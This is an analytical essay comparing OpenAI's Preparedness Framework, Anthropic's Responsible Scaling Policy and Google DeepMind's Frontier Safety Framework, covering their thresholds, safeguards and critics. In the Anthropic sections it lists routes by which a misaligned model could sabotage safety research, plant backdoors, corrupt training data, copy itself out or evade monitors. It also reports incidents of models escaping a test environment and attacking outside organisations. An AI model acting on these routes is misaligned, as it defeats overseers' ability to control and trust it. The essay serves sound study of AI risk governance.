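OpenAI has not published its reasoning on the pathogen for each test, but it must think biological weapons pass all five, because it tracks them. The pathogen in this scenario is an old one, but a novice's ability to make it is new, since a novice with the tools of 2021 would probably have failed.

OpenAI does not say which test the nuclear device fails. Its main argument is that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", which is an objection about measurement. The physical obstacles also affect plausibility, but OpenAI reserves its research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, so it must think the danger is possible. A risk can therefore lose its threshold because the company cannot test for it, even when nobody doubts the size of the harm.

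The crisis scenario fails in a different way. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a standoff, and officers on one side ask a model to interpret the other's troop movements. The model overstates the chance of an attack, and their government fires first. Researchers could run simulated crises and count how often a model recommends escalation, but they would learn much less about whether real leaders would follow its advice. The bigger obstacle is the requirement that the harm be net new, because the same leaders could have started the same war in 2021 on bad advice from people.

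A war started on an AI's advice should not count as a new outcome just because AI was involved. If that were enough, every AI risk would pass the test and it would be useless. On a sensible reading, the test excludes most of what Ord calls existential risk factors, at least where AI makes an old catastrophe more likely without enabling anyone new to cause it.

OpenAI's tests can exclude the larger of two dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI advice raises the chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 100,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that a model gives a novice, who previously had no chance, a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people with a virus. That adds 500 expected deaths. Only the virus risk would meet OpenAI's tests.

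In the fourth scenario, governments, companies and voters hand over decisions to AI systems a few at a time, until they can no longer take them back. Testing a single model would not reveal this, because it depends on how millions of people use many models. Losing influence might not count as severe harm either, because OpenAI's definition covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. The harm would not qualify as irremediable while people could still reverse course. It might qualify once they no longer could, but a warning would then come too late to help. OpenAI's closest published decision is on persuasion, which it also regarded as a problem for society to solve.

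AI self-improvement, one of OpenAI's tracked categories, fits the five tests awkwardly. Speeding up AI research does not itself kill anyone. The harm would come from dangerous abilities arriving sooner, or from people losing track of what their systems can do. OpenAI calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but also describes the acceleration as "hard-to-track" and its consequences as "hard-to-predict". It can measure how well a model does research, but that falls short of measuring the harm. There are good reasons to track self-improvement, but OpenAI has applied its tests more leniently here than it did to persuasion. It calls the whole process a "holistic" assessment, which seems accurate, since the tests guide the choice of categories without settling it.

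### What the High and Critical levels trigger

Version 2 has only two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route. OpenAI sets these levels for biology and self-improvement as follows.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
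| What High triggers | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Stronger security |
| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
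| What Critical triggers | A halt on further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and work on pandemic preparedness | The same halt |

OpenAI tests models mainly on biological weapons, because biological attacks could be more severe than chemical ones, and applies the results to chemical weapons too. Its example of a highly dangerous new threat is an agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top class, which spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. Such an agent could cause millions of deaths.

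The biological thresholds are higher than they were in the beta. The 2023 beta rated a model high if it helped an expert develop any new threat, because OpenAI thought even a weak one was an early sign of worse to come. In version 2, helping an expert counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous. The beta also rated a model critical if it enabled anyone to make a known threat. Version 2 rates such a model High, so this capability no longer triggers a halt. However, comparing models with the tools of 2021 keeps the thresholds from rising as other companies' models improve, which would happen if OpenAI compared its models with whatever else was on the market.

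For self-improvement, OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. Making that step in a fifth of the time would mean four weeks instead of about twenty, and the pace would have to last for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, so by the time it could confirm the result, the fast research would already have been going on for months. OpenAI intends the superhuman research scientist as the earlier warning.

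A High rating for self-improvement leads only to better security against theft of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique on an internet forum, argues that when OpenAI uses such a model internally, the rating should also lead to safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That seems right, because a company speeds up its own research by using the model in-house, often before release, and filters on public requests would do little about this risk.

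In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level for self-improvement, the first model it had released to outside users that did, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this, and noted that it had increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, which is more than the self-improvement entry requires. But the model was also Critical for cyberattacks, a category with its own rules on misalignment, so it is impossible to tell what OpenAI would have done about self-improvement alone.

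The halt is the strongest rule in the framework, but it ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself sets. OpenAI had not written that standard by April 2025. When it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for a model called Astra in August 2026, it paused only the work that did not yet meet its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

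All three tracked categories require the same halt at the Critical level, so they can be ranked only by their requirements at the High level. A High rating for cyberattacks triggers stronger security, safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, safeguards against misalignment. A High rating for biology triggers the first two, and a High rating for self-improvement triggers only the first. OpenAI explains the extra cyber rule by saying that a model good at hacking might break through its own controls and so weaken OpenAI's defences against every other risk.

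Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, both told Goldman and Kahn that companies were racing to the bottom. The forum critique approves of the clause because it makes OpenAI be open about lowering its standards. The clause's weak point is the judgement about overall risk, which covers only the risk OpenAI adds and so can miss the combined increase from several companies.

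### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the shorter list as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it handles lesser harms through other policies. Advances in reasoning had also let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. A company in that position has an incentive to prefer risks it can test automatically, and a virology exam is much easier to automate than a study of how a model affects an election.

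Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how firmly version 2 binds the company. They used affordance analysis, a method for working out what an object or document lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it. A rule can demand an action, with no way around it, or request it, or merely allow it. They classified what version 2 has OpenAI do about each of the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature.

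They found that version 2 demands evaluation of none of the 24 types of risk and requests some evaluation of three: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and failures of governance. Governance failures are included because AI could improve itself too fast for oversight to keep up. Version 2 requests research, but not regular evaluation, for three more types, and only allows evaluation of the other eighteen. Within the weapons category, it does not request evaluation of whether AI can help with autonomous weapons or powerful conventional explosives.

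Three out of 24 is a poor measure of how much danger OpenAI ignores, because the catalogue's entries differ greatly in scope. One covers weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm together, while environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems have an entry each. OpenAI also tests for bias, false statements and some other problems outside the framework, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. Any voluntary policy would fail a test that looks for demands. Coggins and colleagues also point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but so is every other company's.

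Their evidence about who makes the decisions is more specific to OpenAI. Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints the panel's members, decides on the resources for the work, and can reject the panel's advice or act without it. The board can reverse such a decision but isn't required to.

They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because version 2 no longer has a medium level. This is less convincing because the beta already allowed the release of medium models, and in biology that level meant helping existing experts create known threats.

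Coggins and colleagues also object to three of the five tests, which require a risk to be measurable, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. They argue that an ability can fail these tests and still enable severe harm, and the nuclear scenarios support this. A company can't set a useful threshold for something it can't measure, which is a reason to leave such a risk out of the testing programme. It isn't a reason to leave the risk without safeguards fixed in advance, but OpenAI uses the five tests to decide that as well.

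Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a narrower change. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse. Such tests matter because an attacker with access to the model might fine-tune it the same way and get more dangerous help. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Goldman and Kahn report that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework. According to the forum critique, OpenAI had not kept the fine-tuning promise anyway, nor its promise of independent audits. Version 2 replaces those audits with outside evaluation where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, a commitment the critique calls weaker but more honest.

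The critique's main complaint is that OpenAI never defines how sure it has to be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no standard of evidence. It is also unclear whether the High level for biology means that the model helps nearly every novice or one in ten thousand. The critique also questions whether behavioral tests can show that models are aligned, because a model with harmful goals could behave well until after its release. Even so, it describes version 2 as better than the beta, which had a single sentence on alignment.

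### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The announcement followed a breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

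OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by late November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still covers the same three tracked categories and assesses models against High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force, alongside a Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new laws.

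The same three categories also shape how OpenAI organises its staff. The beta gave one Preparedness team the job of running evaluations, forecasting risks and looking for unknown ones. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. The spokesperson did not mention anyone responsible for nuclear weapons or the other research categories.

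In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level for cyberattacks by 1 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, while the company was still rewriting the framework.

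## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from biosafety levels to a COVID-19 benchmark

Anthropic modelled the structure of its first framework, released in September 2023, on the rules for handling dangerous microbes. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, people handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and they need little more than gloves and a sink. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms, often in pressurised suits. Each known microbe is assigned a level with a list of precautions, so a laboratory knows what it has to build before a sample arrives.

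Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels in the same way. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave advice on weapons no more useful than a search engine's. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act by themselves to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but promised to work out how to test for it before training a level 3 model.

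This scheme assumed that a developer could know the hazard before choosing the containment. That works for most microbes because doctors already know how the disease spreads and how often it kills. Nobody knows what a new AI model can do until it exists, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. A laboratory also tries to keep its microbes contained, whereas an AI company sells the public access to its models.

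*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in its changelog how Anthropic gave up the scheme in stages. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels to describe only sets of safeguards, not models, and gave each dangerous ability its own threshold. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For instance, a model might be dangerous in biology but still poor at research. In February 2026, with version 3, Anthropic stopped listing the safeguards that future abilities would need, having found such lists "overly rigid". It still uses the old levels to describe safeguards already in place.

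Version 3 calls for a "strong argument" rather than a list. The argument is meant to show that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This resembles a safety case, the structured argument that operators of nuclear plants and railways must make before they can run them. Anthropic had been moving toward this approach since 2024, when *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described drawing on practices from "other high-consequence industries".

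An argument can adapt to a hazard that nobody foresaw, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a list of requirements, because judging its strength is partly a matter of opinion, while an inspector can see whether a lab has an airlock. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial, but people could hold Anthropic accountable for it only because the company had set a specific deadline.

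### From CBRN to COVID-19

Anthropic changed its weapons threshold as much as its levels. In 2024 the threshold covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and in March 2025 Anthropic added a second, higher threshold for help to governments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains both. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons, and separates new weapons from existing ones.

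| Version and threshold | Who gets the help | Weapons | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | CBRN | Not stated |
| 2.2, higher | State programmes with moderate resources and their own experts | CBRN | Not stated |
| 3.0, non-novel | People with a basic technical background | Chemical, biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
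| 3.0, novel | Attackers such as a moderately funded team with experts | Chemical, biological | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
| 3.4, non-novel | As in 3.0 | Chemical, biological | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, novel | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Chemical, biological | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest.

The change of actor may matter as much as the change of weapons. A government with moderate resources might plausibly build a nuclear bomb with some extra help. The team described in version 3.4, with "millions of dollars" and some recent PhDs, could not build one however good the advice. Anthropic has not given this as its reason for dropping nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threshold would have served little purpose once the policy was about small teams.

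COVID-19 is the only past disaster that Anthropic uses as a benchmark. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is thousands of times OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and about a fiftieth of what the forecasting tournament counted as a catastrophe. Anthropic compares "consequences", not only deaths, so a weapon that killed fewer people but shut down the world economy might also qualify. The row for novel weapons covers both chemical and biological weapons, but in practice it is about engineered pandemics, because a chemical weapon almost certainly would not qualify. Chemicals don't spread from person to person, and the worst chemical attacks have killed thousands.

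In May 2026, with version 3.3, Anthropic revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because the harm no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. But where version 3.0 only required a model to give attackers significant help, the model now has to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise design such a weapon, and take the team from design through to release. A model that doubled the speed of a team that already had such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one. The new threshold would, however, cover a model that let a team without a specialist produce something about as bad as COVID-19, which was not harmful enough to count under the old one. It is therefore hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

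The point of comparison is what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's of 2021.

### The four thresholds and what they rank first

The current policy has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
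|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Replace a scarce specialist on a weapons team | Carry out serious sabotage from a trusted position, if something led it to try | Replace top research teams or dramatically speed them up |
| Harm in view | Catastrophic damage | COVID-19 or worse | Higher odds of a later global catastrophe | Threats to international security, or a rapid shift in the balance of power |
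| Anthropic's own plan | Keep its existing safeguards | Extend them to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Research stronger security, log and search its own AI development, assess alignment, get outside review |
| Security it recommends to the industry | Protection against opportunistic thieves | About RAND level 4 | Limits on what models can reach inside the company | About RAND level 4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |
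| Can it oblige Anthropic to delay development? | No | No | No | In two scenarios |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in a plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves the figures in various laws to separate documents. Its bar is much higher than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, but also vaguer.

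Automated research comes first by most of the five signs of an implicit ranking. It is the only threshold that can oblige Anthropic to delay development, and the only one that requires outside review if Anthropic has redacted so much of its published risk assessment that readers can't judge it. It also calls for the strictest security. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold by July.

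Novel weapons rank second, since Anthropic recommends protection against theft by states for them too. The other two risks are harder to rank. Anthropic assesses all four in a report every three to six months, so the frequency of testing does little to distinguish them. But a powerful model that stays inside the company requires an extra analysis within 30 days only if it greatly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. Limiting the analysis to those two risks makes sense up to a point, because the public can't ask an unreleased model how to grow a virus, though someone who stole the model could.

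Cyberattack has no row in the table. Version 2.2 listed it among abilities under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold. Anthropic explained that the right threshold and safeguards for such abilities were unclear, and that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary if the same abilities also helped defenders. For weapons, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement" in defence. The distinction is sensible, because a company can use a model to find and fix holes in its own software before attackers find them, but nobody can protect eight billion people from a new virus in the same way.

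Version 3 dropped even the ongoing assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in version 3.0, and the change notes for the four later versions do not mention cyberattack. The old explanation is also weaker now. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, its first model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). OpenAI, whose models also got much better at hacking that year, treated the same ability as grounds for its strictest rating. Anthropic may well handle cyberattack under its usage rules, but the policy sets no level at which it requires stronger safeguards.

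### Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe

Until 2026 misalignment had no threshold of its own. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do this work, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold and gave misalignment a separate row, at first called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities".

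Although the timing looks convenient, Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the old threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

A model reaches the new threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The sabotage doesn't have to cause immediate deaths. Anthropic's main concern is models that work inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence that the successors are safe. Such tampering would generally be irreversible only if it went unnoticed, since engineers who discovered it could usually undo it.

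This wording nearly matches Ord's definition of an existential risk factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hides a flaw in its successor, raising the chance of a later disaster that kills 100 million people from 1% to 3%. The sabotage would add two million expected deaths, although the only visible event would be a change to some code. Anthropic has made one such risk factor a threshold, whereas OpenAI's requirement that a harm be net new excludes most of them.

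Anthropic has written such a threat model only for sabotage, though. In the earlier example of a nuclear standoff, officers ask a model to interpret troop movements and it overstates the danger. Anthropic's threshold would cover this if the model did it to serve some aim of its own, and the company expects the threshold to apply one day to models used in government. The threshold would not cover an honest mistake by the model, or officers trusting a good model too much, because neither is sabotage, even though either could lead to the same war.

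The threshold is low, since a model needs only a "moderate" capacity for acting independently and for deception, and the sabotage only has to be plausible. The consequences of crossing it are also light, since Anthropic promises only to describe the risk in its reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it can make a strong argument that its models will not commit such sabotage.

### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

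Anthropic first made that argument at length in October 2025, as a rehearsal. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3, again rated the risk very low. In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It raised the rating to "low" in August.

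Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case in eight claims about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it calls Model 2. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out how the claims fit together. Anthropic begins with eight routes by which a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage. It could:

- quietly do poor work on safety research
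- deliberately undermine a particular piece of safety research
- leave backdoors in code for a later model to use
- corrupt a later model's training data
- copy itself to computers outside the company
- keep running unnoticed inside the company
- interfere with research at other AI developers
- interfere with the decisions of major governments

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it has already seen, a hidden kind that affects nearly everything a model does, and a hidden kind that appears only in certain situations. It estimates each kind in the same way:

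risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already seen | High | Low | Low |
| Hidden and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Hidden and occasional | Low, taken together with the harm | | Low |

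Anthropic argues that the misalignment it has already seen comes from models sometimes trying too hard to finish a task, and shows no sign of a longer-term aim. It thinks hidden, pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up in testing, or in earlier models that it trained in similar ways. Hidden misalignment that appears only occasionally is easier to miss, so Anthropic relies more on the argument that a model would probably have to attempt sabotage many times to succeed, and that Anthropic's monitors would probably catch at least one attempt.

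Most of this depends on the first of the eight claims, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence. Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would have noticed a problem if there were one. If models can hide their plans, it has underestimated both the chance that hidden misalignment exists and the chance that its monitors miss it. These are two of the three factors it multiplies together, so the product would be much too low.

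Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its analysis. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it seems. Biologists don't face this problem, because microbes can't recognise tests. The assessment also includes a review by Claude, even though it is meant to check whether Claude is hiding something.

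The forum post's author found several of the arguments unsatisfying. For example, Anthropic's main argument that its eight routes are enough is that it tried hard to think of others. The author also notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident when the report came out. That incident came to light when Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.

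The rating rose because of incidents like these. SiliconANGLE reported that three of Anthropic's models had carried out real cyberattacks on outside organisations during internal tests. Anthropic's policy therefore covers some cyberattacks, but only those where the model itself goes wrong, not those where a person uses it to attack someone. The new rating is still a verbal label rather than a probability, so readers can't compare it with the percentages from Ord or the forecasting tournament. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

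### What Anthropic will do alone

The most disputed change in version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and now promises only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its competitors do. It will argue for more demanding measures, including protection against theft by states, but "cannot commit to following" them by itself.

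Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

From the start, the policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions, but in 2023 it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and lower them if others did not match them, but under version 3 it begins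 with weaker safeguards and raises them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

For automated research, this makes a practical difference. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have required security against theft by states, at the very least. If METR is right about July, Anthropic may have reached roughly that point under a policy that requires it to do research on security and publish reports. (Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that the level above RAND's level 4 is not currently achievable by anyone.)

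Version 3 also has rules for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish the comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic has also promised to say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

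These are good rules for honesty, and OpenAI's framework has nothing as detailed. But they do not limit the total risk, because every company could follow them, report that its own share is small, and continue.

Two rules could still require Anthropic to delay, and both apply only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But neither rule applies when the race is close and one company is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either rule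 applies. Since version 3.1 it has stated that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was real. A report that discloses high risk will not have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will treat the change as permission to weaken their own rules. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation.

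In Anthropic's defence, they argue that dropping the promise and explaining why was better than either alternative. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used the exit, which would have tempted the company to pretend that the added risk was small. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

The case for pausing depends on how much safer the world is because Anthropic stays at the frontier, and neither side can show this. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can argue that its staying makes the world safer, and several do. Still, a promise that a company would not keep falsely reassures the public, so Williams and Freund's preference seems right as long as the new reports tell people things they would not otherwise learn.

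Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company had left its biological weapons filters off for contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, during which they had 133 million chats with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters are among the safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever anyone else does. A security blogger's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its previous assessment of the weapons risk because of it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

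Anthropic has also met some of the public goals that came with version 3. In February it set out to build an automated system at least as good at getting past Anthropic's weapons filters as all the outsiders the company pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

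Outside review is supposed to make up for this. Under the policy, reviewers in the full process must keep certain information confidential but can otherwise publish what they like. METR's reviewers had less freedom when they assessed the misalignment argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects better terms in future.

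## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and other developers' lists

Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and Anthropic by adding nuclear risks to its safety framework. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered biological weapons and mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only as possible later additions. By September 2025 the company had combined all four in one CBRN category. That month it also added a category for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category.

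Both categories remain in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company published on 17 April. The other two categories are cyberattack and one that combines AI research and misalignment. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

### Critical and tracked levels

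Google calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets each one at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. An alert threshold slightly below each critical level warns staff that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm.

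| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, critical | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattack, critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on that scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding harm on that scale | 2+ |
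| AI research: acceleration, critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation, critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| CBRN, tracked | Help the same attackers enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |

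When a model reaches either kind of level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. At a critical level it must also write a safety case, and an internal body has to accept the result before release.

### What the security levels rank

The numbers come from RAND's scale for protecting model weights, which runs from 1 to 5 based on the strongest attackers each level is meant to stop. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who attack whatever target looks easy. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

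Google DeepMind devised level 2+ itself. It adds measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND's level 3 is aimed at much the same attackers, so the step from 2+ to 3 is smaller than it looks. Google DeepMind's version of level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and its level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data centres.

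Google DeepMind (2025) said the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". If its levels reflect severity, fully automated AI research ranks first, accelerated research second, and weapons, cyberattack and manipulation tie for third. But Google's reasons for each level also concern who would steal the model, whether anyone could defend against it, and how much tighter security would slow research.

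For CBRN weapons, Google reasons that some attacks are so hard to defend against that a stolen or leaked model could do great damage. It recommends security no higher than level 2+ because the people who would gain most from the model's help have modest resources, and probably couldn't carry out a theft that would take level 3 security to stop. This assumes that the thief and the attacker are the same. A criminal group might steal the weights and sell them, or a state might steal them and then lose control of them, and attackers who couldn't have stolen the weights themselves could then get them. Anthropic recommends about level 4 for models that help make new biological weapons, though its threshold for these models concerns better-funded attackers.

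Google's reasoning about cyberattack is almost the reverse. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage. It thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much. It argues that harm from manipulation would build up more slowly and that society could defend itself. The three categories therefore share a security level for different reasons, so the shared level is little evidence of whether the dangers are equally large.

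Someone who stole a model that accelerates AI research could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Google recommends only level 3 for such a model, because it expects much of the acceleration to come from the tools and working methods around the model, which the thief wouldn't get. If the stolen model fully automated research, a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond the other critical levels. There might be no defence against the results, so Google recommends level 4 despite its drawbacks.

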